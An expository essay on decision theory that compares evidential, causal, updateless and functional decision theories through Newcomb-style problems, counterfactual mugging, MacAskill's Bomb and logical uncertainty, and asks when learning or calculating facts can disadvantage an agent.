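The objection to Newcomb's Soda doesn't help the EDT agent here. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly and is already nearly certain that she will pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she keeps her money only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, so that she can't consider what it would indicate. A CDT agent refuses because she sees that paying wouldn't remove any termites.

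### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways of dealing with a choice that one expects to see differently later. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan that she expects to follow. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even though another act, considered on its own, would look better at the time.

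In the Allais example, the player prefers the switch at X before the die roll and at Y afterwards. If she is naive, she pays a penny to move it to X and another to move it back. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would move it back, so she leaves it at Y and pays nothing, though she might pay more than a penny for a lock that held it at X. If she is resolute, she pays one penny to move it to X and leaves it there.

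EDT agents of each kind would do as follows in the transparent Newcomb problem, if someone offers them the blindfold before the forecast.

| Chooser | Pays for the blindfold | If she sees a full box B | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | Up to $979,000 | Does not look | $990,000 minus the price |
| Resolute | Nothing | Takes only box B | $990,010 |

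The naive chooser doesn't buy the blindfold because she sincerely plans to leave the $1,000 behind. She expects to win about $990,010, but the predictor forecasts what she will do rather than what she plans to do. The sophisticated chooser knows herself better, so she buys the blindfold. She could pay nearly everything it brings her and still gain.

The resolute chooser does best and pays nothing, but it is less clear why she keeps to her plan. She may value keeping to plans for its own sake, in which case she gives up $1,000 for something she wants. But if she values only money, she takes $1,000,000 when she could take $1,001,000. McClennen defends resolute choice on pragmatic grounds, arguing that agents who can carry out such plans do better, by their own standards, than agents who can't. A defender of CDT can grant this and still deny that leaving the $1,000 is rational.

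### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

David Lewis, who took both boxes, gave this dispute its name. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he describes one-boxers with their millions taunting two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. He answers that he has no choice about the million, which is either there for him or not. He can only choose whether to take the $1,000, so he would be $1,000 poorer if he took one box than if he took both.

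Joyce's story of Rachel and Irene makes the same point. Rachel chose $1,000 over nothing, while Irene chose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* likewise distinguishes success due to one's opportunities from success due to one's decisions.

When Gibbard and Harper say that a predictor can make irrational people rich, they are not just making an excuse for losing, since a rich person's choice may have played no part in putting the money in the box. Stalnaker accepts that the choice is excellent evidence about the money. In Stalnaker (1980), the published text of his letter to Lewis, he says that someone who has rationally taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million, and that if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. But this is no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since that would have changed the fair odds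 without changing whether the million was there.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow explains why one-boxing seems attractive anyway. An agent chooses between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both hold $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that the agent would take Lefty, and both hold $10 if the predictor forecast Righty. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A CDT agent is indifferent because both boxes hold the same amount.

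Gallow says the preference for Lefty comes from an illusion of control. The agent controls what she will have reason to believe about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money itself. To dispel the illusion, he suggests imagining a friend who can see into the boxes. Whether the friend sees $100 in each box or $10 in each, she watches the agent pay $90 for something the agent could have had for nothing.

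The blindfold looks very bad by this test if the agent buys it after the forecast. Suppose she pays the full $979,000, puts it on and takes one box. If box B is full, she ends up with $21,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. If it is empty, she ends up $979,000 in debt when she could have had $1,000. She is $980,000 worse off either way, and her friend, who can see inside box B, knows this before she pays. The test doesn't count against buying the blindfold *before* the forecast, because the purchase then affects what the predictor puts in the box.

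Lewis called this managing the news, and said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong evidence for it, because FDT also recommends taking one box there, and whatever flaws FDT has don't come from behaving like an ostrich. They offer a new case in which an EDT agent does mismanage the news, and argue that it also exposes a flaw in her argument from riches. Wells goes further and constructs a problem in which he thinks the argument from riches is sound and counts against EDT. That argument is already awkward for an EDT agent in the transparent-box problem, where she ends up as poor as a CDT agent.

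Most of Gallow's paper concerns foreknowledge, which he defines as beliefs that future events cause, for instance through an oracle. He argues that it raises no new problem for CDT. Suppose an agent can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle tells her it will land tails. If she used the coin's 50% chance, she would value the bet at +$25 and accept it, which is absurd. Gallow's version of CDT holds fixed everything that her choice doesn't cause, including how the coin will land. The bet is then worth −$50, so she declines it.

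He also denies that a forecast of a bad choice can excuse it. If an oracle tells someone that she will take $1 rather than $100, she should still take the $100. People often know that they will sleep through a meeting they ought to attend, but that doesn't make it reasonable to stay in bed. An agent can know what she will do without its being inevitable, because if she were to choose well, she would not have had that knowledge. A two-boxer can similarly say that the predictor's success shows only that people are predictable, not that they are choosing what is in the box.

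Foreknowledge that depends on the agent's own choice is harder to handle. In another of Gallow's cases, the agent must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. She wins $90 if she flips the black coin and it lands heads, loses $90 if it lands tails, and wins or loses nothing if she flips the white coin. Without further information, she would flip the black coin and expect to gain $30. But an oracle tells her that whichever coin she flips will land tails.

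If she flips the black coin, the oracle's news was about that coin and she loses $90. If she flips the white coin, the news was about the white coin, and flipping the black one would still have been a good bet. So CDT favours the white coin if she is more than 25% confident that she will flip the black one, and the black coin if she is less confident. As she becomes confident that she will flip one coin, CDT comes to favour the other. Gallow accepts that this is a problem for CDT but says it is an old one, familiar from the story of a man who tries to avoid Death when Death has already predicted where he will go.

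Defenders of two-boxing also disagree about why it is right. The usual argument is that one act is better than another if it does better in every possible state and the agent can't affect which state is actual. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018) presents counterexamples to this principle, then defends two-boxing with a different argument that doesn't rely on it.

### The one-boxer's answer

A one-boxer can challenge the conditional Lewis relies on. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone who hasn't yet decided has very good reason to say that if he took both boxes, he would get only $1,000. He has no reason to say that he would get $1,001,000. He can therefore reasonably say that he would get more by taking one box, even though he knows that if he takes one box, he will be leaving behind $1,000 he could have had. Both ways of speaking are natural, so ordinary language doesn't settle which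 should guide his choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Lewis's conditional leaves out an important dependence between the agent's choice and the prediction of it. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. They say that imagining the agent choosing differently while an accurate forecast of her choice stays the same is as mistaken as imagining a working calculator displaying 3159 while the sum is still 7336. If the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent who leaves with $1,000 says that she would have had nothing had she taken one box. This assumes that the predictor would have made a mistake on just this occasion.

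For the same reason, they don't accept the argument that two-boxing wins because it is better whatever is in the box. Two-boxing is better if we hold the forecast fixed while we vary the act, but one-boxing is better if we let the forecast vary with the act. Each theory has its own version of this test, so passing that version can't show that the theory is right.

To the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, they reply that she rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. Rachel can't easily say that the better options were closed to her, because to get them she only had to be someone who would predictably take one box. They grant that the charge has some force against EDT, whose agents also choose badly in other problems. But when made against a theory without those failings, the charge assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

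Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why one-boxing isn't just another case of managing the news. They borrow a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, in which a CDT agent is offered two contracts. She can sign the first before the forecast, and it binds her to take one box. She can sign the second before the lesion can cause cancer, and it binds her not to smoke. She will eagerly sign the first and reject the second, since not smoking does nothing about the lesion. The two problems are therefore different by her own causal standards. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion doesn't.

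Many one-boxers seem to have something like this in mind, rather than the value of good news. When Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers followed EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where an EDT agent takes two. One class's opinions don't settle what is rational, but they suggest that objections to EDT don't address much of the case for one-boxing.

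One-boxers can also use Gallow's example of the friend to support their own view. A friend who can see into the boxes will always want the agent to take both, and is right that doing so would get her another $1,000. But if the agent is disposed to take only one box, her friend will nearly always see the million in it. An agent disposed to follow the friend's advice will seldom have the chance to win the million.

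Yudkowsky and Soares say they would probably endorse self-binding or self-blinding if it were important for getting good results, so they don't claim that wanting a contract or a blindfold is a defect in itself. They object that an agent has to foresee the problem, find someone to sell her the contract and pay for it, when she could do as well by predictably acting as if she had signed. A CDT agent can accept all of this before the forecast is made, but afterward she will point out that she didn't sign and that nothing she does now will change the forecast.

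She has missed something on Wednesday only if the forecast varies with her choice in a way that should matter to her, even though her choice doesn't cause the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this dependence for their own examples, where they can stipulate what the predictor is modelling. They admit they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision in this way, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A CDT agent doesn't need such a method, because she counts only what her act would cause.

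## Can an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance be harmed by learning?

An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and keeps to it can be harmed by learning a fact only if other people respond to the learning itself. If they respond only to its policy, the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring the fact and do exactly as well as it would have without that knowledge. CDT and EDT agents lack this protection because they make a new decision each time they learn something.

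### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced UDT in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The algorithm chooses by comparing what would follow from each output it could return on that input. Every program that runs the algorithm on that input would return the same output, and so would any program that gets the same answers by a different routine, such as a predictor's accurate model of the algorithm.

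Dai treats the physical universe as a program with the algorithm somewhere inside it. The algorithm doesn't know which program the universe is, so it considers many candidates and returns the output Y with the highest value:

Value of output Y = Σ P(E if Y) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how the candidate programs run, and P(E if Y) is the probability the algorithm assigns to that history if it returns Y. Dai admits that parts of this are placeholders. Nobody knows how an algorithm should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, or how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

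The sum is not conditional on what the algorithm has observed. An ordinary agent who sees a coin land heads gives tails a probability of zero from then on. Dai's algorithm ignores the worlds where the coin landed tails only if its output on seeing heads has no effect there. Usually it has none, but if someone in a tails world is predicting what the algorithm would do on seeing heads, the output does affect that world, and the algorithm takes that effect into account.

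This first version chooses one output at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. She gets nothing if a simulation of her that saw the other side of the coin asks for a different amount. If she expects the simulation to ask for $10, she will ask for $10 too, although an agent who always asks for $20 always gets it. In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once.

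Value of policy π = Σ P(S) × U(π and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. P(S) is the agent's prior probability for S, and U(π and S) is the value of the outcome if S holds and she follows π. She then performs the act that the best policy assigns to what she has observed.

Others proposed choosing policies before Dai did. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) traces the idea to Gauthier (1994) and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), and notes that Meacham published a similar procedure in 2010.

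Choosing policies also doesn't commit anyone to a view about what a decision can influence besides its effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats these as separate questions. An agent may update or not, and she may evaluate her options in an evidential, causal or functional way, which makes six theories in all. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because she judges her policy from a point before the forecast, when it can still affect what the predictor does. But she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an updateless EDT agent cooperates. (In this game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would rather both cooperate.)

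Despite the name, a good "updateless" policy usually responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of 5 red and 5 white, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw. Her score depends on how much probability she gave to the colour that came up. Judged before the first draw, the best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. This is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red, which are the same probabilities an updating agent would state.

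The philosopher Will MacAskill overlooks this in an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines someone whose prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but who then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He says that an agent who maximises expected utility by her prior would take the avocado. Abram Demski replies in a comment on the essay that the best policy by her prior is to take whichever she turns out to like. If she was 70% confident of preferring avocado, always taking avocado would have a 70% chance of giving her the sandwich she prefers, while waiting to find out would guarantee it.

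### Counterfactual mugging

UDT gives a different answer from both older theories in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays her $1,000 only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. She knows all of this. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

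If Omega predicts perfectly, the two policies have the following values before the toss.

Pay on heads: 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450

Refuse on heads: $0

A UDT agent pays, even though she knows that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return. The policy of paying has the higher value whenever Omega's predictions are more than 55% accurate. In Dai's version the prize is $10,000, which makes the policy worth $4,950.

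CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they know the result, but both would have agreed if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega predicts by copying the agent, and explains when each agent switches from agreeing to refusing.

| When someone asks her to commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega copies her | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After that, but before she learns the result | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
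| After she learns that the coin landed heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

A CDT agent commits only while this can still affect the copy. An EDT agent agrees for longer, because until she learns the result, her decision is evidence of what Omega will predict. (The table assumes that neither of them thinks she might be the copy herself. If she does, she may reach UDT's answer.)

An EDT agent therefore has a reason to avoid learning how the coin landed. Suppose she leaves a standing order to pay the $100 on heads, which she can cancel until midnight. Omega will announce the result before midnight unless she asks it not to, and it has also predicted whether she will ask. If she hears that the coin landed heads, she will cancel the order. Omega has foreseen this, so the arrangement is worth nothing to her. If she asks for silence, she will let the order stand and can expect to gain $450, so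 she would pay up to that much for the silence. A UDT agent would pay nothing, because she lets the order stand whatever she hears.

### Why the best policy can't get worse

The UDT agent has no use for silence because, in general, being able to observe a signal before acting gives an agent more policies to choose from and removes none. Without the signal, her only policies are to do A, to do B, and so on. With it, she can choose an act for each thing the signal might show. If there are two acts and the signal can show two things, she has four policies: the two she already had, always A and always B, and two that make her act depend on the signal.

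Let V₀ be the value of a policy without the signal and V₁ its value with the signal. Suppose that access to the signal changes nothing except the set of policies she can choose from. Someone who does A whatever the signal shows then has the same prospects as someone who does A without seeing it:

V₁(always A) = V₀(A), for every act A

Let A* be the act she would choose without the signal. Since "always A*" is one of her policies once she has the signal, the best of those policies is worth at least as much:

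max over π of V₁(π) ≥ V₁(always A*) = V₀(A*)

It is worth strictly more if some policy that uses the signal is better than every policy that ignores it.

Good's theorem gives a similar conclusion only if other people's actions don't depend on the agent's choices. Here, they can forecast her policy and respond to it. But if she always does A*, her policy is the same whether or not she sees the signal, so they treat her the same either way. Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation therefore holds even when other people are involved.

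The proof requires only that the agent rank policies once, by a single standard, so it also covers agents who don't maximize expected utility. One is the cautious agent in Bradley and Steele's urn example, who would pay to avoid learning which urn a coin had picked. Suppose she applies her rule to whole policies before she learns anything. Betting whichever urn it is has an expected utility of 1, betting on only one of the urns could be worth as little as −0.5, and never betting is worth 0. She chooses to bet in either case, so she gains nothing by staying ignorant.

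In the transparent Newcomb problem, the signal is what the agent sees in the boxes. A UDT agent acts like the resolute chooser, taking only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. This policy is worth $10 more than the best she can do blindfolded, so she would decline even a free blindfold.

Yudkowsky has made the same point informally, saying that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything. He says learning just means that she responds to news as her past self would have wanted. He allows an exception where someone punishes her specifically for having learned something, and adds that the punisher will lose by doing so.

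The proof supports the first of these claims for an agent who will reliably follow the policy she chose. It doesn't apply to Neth's Ann, who fears that she will commit the gambler's fallacy if she watches a coin toss. Ann can decide to ignore the toss, but she isn't sure she will follow through. The proof also doesn't cover what happens to the punisher. Someone who can't tell how a person will use her knowledge may be better off avoiding everyone who has that knowledge.

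### Osborne's game with a readable policy

In the game that Wheeler takes from Osborne, learning the state hurts Player 2 because Player 1 then expects her never to play L and switches from B to T. Now suppose that Player 1 can read her policy before he chooses, although he still doesn't know the state.

T gives him a payoff of 1 whatever she does. B gives him 2 if she plays L and 0 otherwise, so if she plays L with probability q, his expected payoff from B is 2q. He prefers B if q is above 1/2 and is indifferent if q is exactly 1/2.

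Against B, L pays her 2 in either state, while the best act for the state (R in state 1, M in state 2) pays her 3. If she plays L with probability q and otherwise the best act for the state, her payoff is:

2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q

She does best with the smallest q that keeps him playing B. If he breaks ties in her favour, that q is 1/2, and she gets 2.5. (If he doesn't, she can set q at 0.51 and get 2.49.) Below 1/2, he switches to T and she gets at most 1.5.

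| Player 2's situation | Player 1 plays | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn the state | B | 2 | 2 |
| Learns it, and he can't read her policy | T | 1 | 3ε |
| Learns it, and he reads that she always plays L | B | 2 | 2 |
| Learns it, and he reads that she plays L half the time | B | 1 | 2.5 |

In the third row she ignores the state, which guarantees her at least as much as she would get without knowing it. The fourth row shows what she gains by using the information. She can carry out this policy without tossing a coin by playing L in state 1 and M in state 2, because from Player 1's point of view she then plays L half the time.

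But half the time she takes a payoff of 2 when she knows that another act would give her 3. If she reconsidered at that point, she would switch, and a Player 1 who foresaw this would go back to T.

Game theorists usually require subgame perfection, which rules out plans that an agent would have reason to abandon when the time came. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so subgame perfection excludes it. UDT drops this requirement. If Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out their threats, Alice will seldom have to carry out hers.

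The figure of 2.5 holds only if Player 1 makes his best reply to whatever policy he reads. If he could first show her a policy of his own, he might promise to play B only if she always plays L, and then she could get at most 2. Demski defends UDT as optimal only in problems with a single decision-maker, and says that this doesn't settle the question for games with several.

### When people respond to the learning itself

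Suppose instead that Player 1 plays T against anyone who has learned the state, whatever her policy. Always playing L is worth 2 to Player 2 if she hasn't looked, but only 2ε if she has. Looking now affects Player 1's move as well as Player 2's set of policies, so the proof doesn't apply. If she looks, her best policy gives her at most 1.5, so a UDT agent will choose not to look.

She will still choose to learn if the penalty for learning is smaller than the benefit. In the version where Player 1 reads her policy, learning the state raises her payoff by 0.5, so she would accept a penalty of 0.4 to learn it but not a penalty of 0.6.

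This differs from an EDT agent's wish that Omega not tell her the result. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would still refuse the information if she could bind her later choices at no loss to herself. The EDT agent would bind herself to pay on heads, and then wouldn't mind hearing the result. The clerk whose robbers threaten anyone who knows the combination would still prefer not to know it. If she is a UDT agent, she declines the information without regret, because no other way of deciding would serve her better.

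People may treat an informed person differently without meaning to punish her. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not know how an agent reasons, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Similarly, a predictor might know only that people who look inside the boxes tend to take both. The predictor would then expect an agent who looks to take both boxes, even if she would have taken only one, so looking puts her at a disadvantage.

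### MacAskill's Bomb

The policy that is best by an agent's prior sometimes requires her to accept a loss that she can see in front of her.

| Problem | What she knowingly gives up | How often | What the policy is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $1,000 | 99% of the time | $979,010 more than always taking both boxes |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | Half the time | $450 more than refusing |
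| Osborne's game, readable policy | 1 | Half the time | 0.5 more than not learning the state |

MacAskill constructs a case in which the loss is far worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

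CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs no money and kills the agent only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of one in 10²⁴. By her prior, Left is better unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state she is in and of what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, and that FDT's advice here is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He answers the reply that nobody is ever completely certain of such facts by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

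Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't deny that the agent does badly. They say that an FDT agent takes the act with the best hypothetical outcome, even if this means imagining that her observations were different and doing badly in the world she actually observes.

One comment on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. A UDT agent who sees a bomb then takes Right, as everyone thinks she should. The objection works only if the simulation also saw a bomb. Then an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real person $100.

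This gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares about the real person. Someone who cares only about whoever she is at the moment will take Right, since Left would burn her if she is real and she has nothing to lose if she is a simulation. The commenter concludes that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone as "me". Since people plausibly have such values, the commenter considers this a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, but not for an AI that could be designed without them. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would have bound herself to take Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter answers that she did not in fact bind herself. A predictor also might not need a simulation that could be mistaken for a person.

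Demski's main defence is that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Bomb has one, since it includes the predictor's error rate. At that rate, agents who take Left nearly always save $100. He compares an agent who objects on seeing the bomb to a gambler who makes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then says the bet was unwise.

The comparison supports the policy better than it supports the act. People accept far larger risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop, so it isn't strange to want to be someone who would take Left. But the gambler has already lost her money, while the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid dying by paying $100. Taking Left at that point doesn't improve her odds of having found an empty box.

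*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by arguing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. This is a good reason to expect that agents who would take Left will find no bomb there. It is less help to such an agent who does find one, because the predictor's forecast didn't match her decision.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, which also defends FDT, objects that critics construct cases in which FDT fails and hold it to a standard they would never apply to any other way of making decisions. That is a fair answer to cases in which someone sets out to punish FDT agents, but in Bomb, what happens to the agent depends only on which box she takes and which box the predictor expected her to take. Bomb therefore falls within the class of problems on which FDT is supposed to do well.

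Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. It requires Parfit's stranded traveller not to pay once he is home, so a driver who can foresee this will leave him in the desert. It also requires an agent to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. If she would take only one when box B is opaque, she has reason to pay for a blindfold. Anyone who wants a theory under which free information never hurts in these problems has to reject the principle in at least some cases.

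Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, reaches MacAskill's verdict in *On Functional Decision Theory* using a case with lower stakes. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of being blackmailed again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom threatened this way. Schwarz calls this insane, since she has already been threatened and can't change that. But he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

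Schwarz also denies that FDT agents clearly do better. Once a blackmailer has made his threat, a person who pays him $1 is far better off than one who refuses. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are threatened. Schwarz accepts that counting this makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But the engineer's best choice depends on the agent's environment, and if someone were punishing FDT agents, she should build a different kind of agent.

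In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. His existence is already settled, as the bomb is, but an FDT agent still considers what would have happened if FDT had given different advice.

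### Commitment or rational choice

The two sides agree about which commitments are worth making in advance, but disagree about whether keeping a commitment is still rational after it has served its purpose. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* attributes the disagreement to predictors who forecast what an agent *would* do in circumstances that may never arise. These predictors turn a decision problem into something like a game, and theories such as UDT and FDT then look irrational "in the odd branch".

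MacAskill suggests that FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT, because those theories assess acts while FDT seems to assess ways of deciding. He prefers to use CDT to assess both. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person she is. Demski replies that this distinction doesn't remove the conflict, since CDT and EDT agents would still often choose FDT for their later decisions.

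Schwarz would instead change what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer exposing the blackmailer to paying him will refuse even if she follows CDT, and she loses nothing by her own standards. This works for agents whose designers or upbringing give them suitable feelings. A person who cares only about money still faces the conflict between a good policy and a costly act.

Another proposal is to read UDT and FDT as theories of commitment and let rival theories define "rational". *Updateless Decision Theory* comes close to this when it describes a UDT agent as acting as if she had already made every commitment she would have liked to make. On this reading, the agent who pays Omega $100 doesn't have to claim that paying is her best option now. She is keeping a commitment that had an expected value of $450 before the coin landed. The result about information still holds, because it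 requires only that she follow her policy, whether or not we call doing so rational.

But unlike a UDT policy, a commitment is usually made at a particular time. Like the contract in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent's resolution to act as a UDT agent can affect only forecasts made after it. In Bomb, the predictor is long dead. If she ran her simulation before the agent made the resolution, the agent has no causal reason to apply the resolution to this case. Under UDT, the agent should still take Left.

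To get that answer from the idea of commitment, the agent has to honour commitments that she never made but would have made from some earlier point of view. Someone who commits today can judge her options by her current beliefs, but a UDT agent needs a prior that leaves out whatever the policy is supposed to disregard, such as how the coin landed, and keeps what she needs to know about Omega and its offer. She may never have held such beliefs, and Dai's rule doesn't specify how to find them.

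## Can working out more facts by reasoning be a disadvantage?

Working out more facts can be a disadvantage even for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. Observations don't harm a UDT agent as long as it has settled beforehand how to respond to them. But it can't settle how to respond to every calculation before doing any, because finding the best policy is itself a calculation.

Standard probability theory leaves out this difficulty because it requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, as if she already knew every digit of pi and the output of every program. Real agents have to work such things out, and until they do, they are uncertain about facts that could not have been otherwise. This is usually called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists "logical updatelessness" among the open problems of decision theory. The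 problem is how to combine UDT, which relies on ordinary probabilities, with logical uncertainty. The paper also notes that UDT makes sense only if an agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might face. An agent who is a small part of the world can't do that. She has to be able to think of new possibilities as she goes along, so her earlier self doesn't know enough to make all her decisions.

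When a policy concerns a coin toss, the natural point from which to judge it is the moment before the toss. A digit of pi was never undecided, so the agent has to pick a stage in her own reasoning and judge policies by what she knew then. If she picks an early stage, she will judge them badly, because she has hardly begun to think about their consequences. By a later stage, she may already have worked out a fact she would have done better to disregard.

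### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it concludes that she would have paid had the digit been even. The digit is in fact 8, so Omega asks for the money.

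Before the agent works out the digit, she thinks it is equally likely to be odd or even, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 for her, the same as with a fair coin.

(Omega might have picked a digit that it knew to be even. To rule this out, we can suppose that it asked her for a random number first and used the digit in that position.)

Suppose she disregards observations in the way UDT recommends, but lets her own calculations affect what she does. If Omega merely tells her that the digit is even, she pays. If she has worked out for herself that it is even, she refuses, because she no longer gives any weight to the possibility that it is odd. Omega can foresee this too, so the offer is worth nothing to her if she is going to do the calculation, and she would pay up to $4,950 to avoid doing it.

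*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers a variant in which someone has to write the decision algorithm before she can calculate the digit. The algorithm will be able to calculate it by the time Omega makes its offer. She would probably write an algorithm that pays even when it has a proof of what the digit is. An agent who lets her calculations change her choice is therefore reflectively inconsistent here, because beforehand she would want to replace her algorithm with one that pays.

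It is less clear what Omega is supposed to predict. If the digit is odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if it were even. With a coin, Omega could run a copy of her and tell the copy that the coin landed heads. It can do the same here if she takes its word for the digit. But if she checks, the copy will check too and find that the digit is odd. A comment on the same post concludes that the problem isn't well defined if she verifies the digit. There is no fact about what she would do after correctly verifying something false. One could ask what she would do if her calculation malfunctioned, but that is a different question.

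*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* addresses this by having Omega alter the agent's program. Omega finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with the opposite one, and runs the rest of the program unchanged. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega asks about that digit, it changes the result from "odd" to "even" and checks whether the altered program hands over $100.

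A critic replies in the comments that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a false arithmetic statement were true, because it depends on how Omega makes the change. An agent who knew the details, and expected a large enough reward, would rewrite her program so that Omega's change produced the answer it rewards. The critic concludes that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if a reflectively consistent agent has to do well in problems like this. The critic also asks whether the agent should still pay if the question is whether 0 is even. The post's author replies that such a change is much harder to make when much of the agent's other knowledge depends on the fact. Hardly any of it depends on a distant digit of pi.

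The objection doesn't affect the version in which Omega tells her the digit, since Omega can run her program on that input. But in that version, being able to calculate the digit doesn't disadvantage her as long as she doesn't check. In the version where she does check, whether her knowledge is a disadvantage depends on what Omega chose to assume about an impossible case.

### Calculating the predictor's forecast

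Working out what another agent will do can also be a disadvantage, even when no one has to imagine false arithmetic. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is at least as good at calculating as the agent. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire calculation. Gary Drescher raised the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) discusses it.

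The agent first works out the forecast and so learns whether box B is full. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both. The predictor can't follow her whole calculation, but it can reason that an agent with so much computing power will discover the forecast and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000. If she had been too slow to work out the forecast, she would have taken one box and won $1,000,000.

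Calculating the forecast has the same effect as looking into transparent boxes. A UDT agent who looks into the boxes does well because she has already decided to take only box B if it is full. She could also decide to take one box whatever her calculation shows, but she has to do so before she gets the result, and the predictor has to be able to tell that she has. She succeeds if she stops reasoning and makes this decision as soon as she has a short argument that agents like her win the million by taking one box. If she first works out everything relevant, including the forecast, her decision comes too late.

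Whether this is a fair test of a decision theory is debatable. A weak predictor may be able to follow a short argument but not a long simulation. Two agents who would both take one box could then fare differently because of how they reached that decision, so the problem wouldn't be decision-determined.

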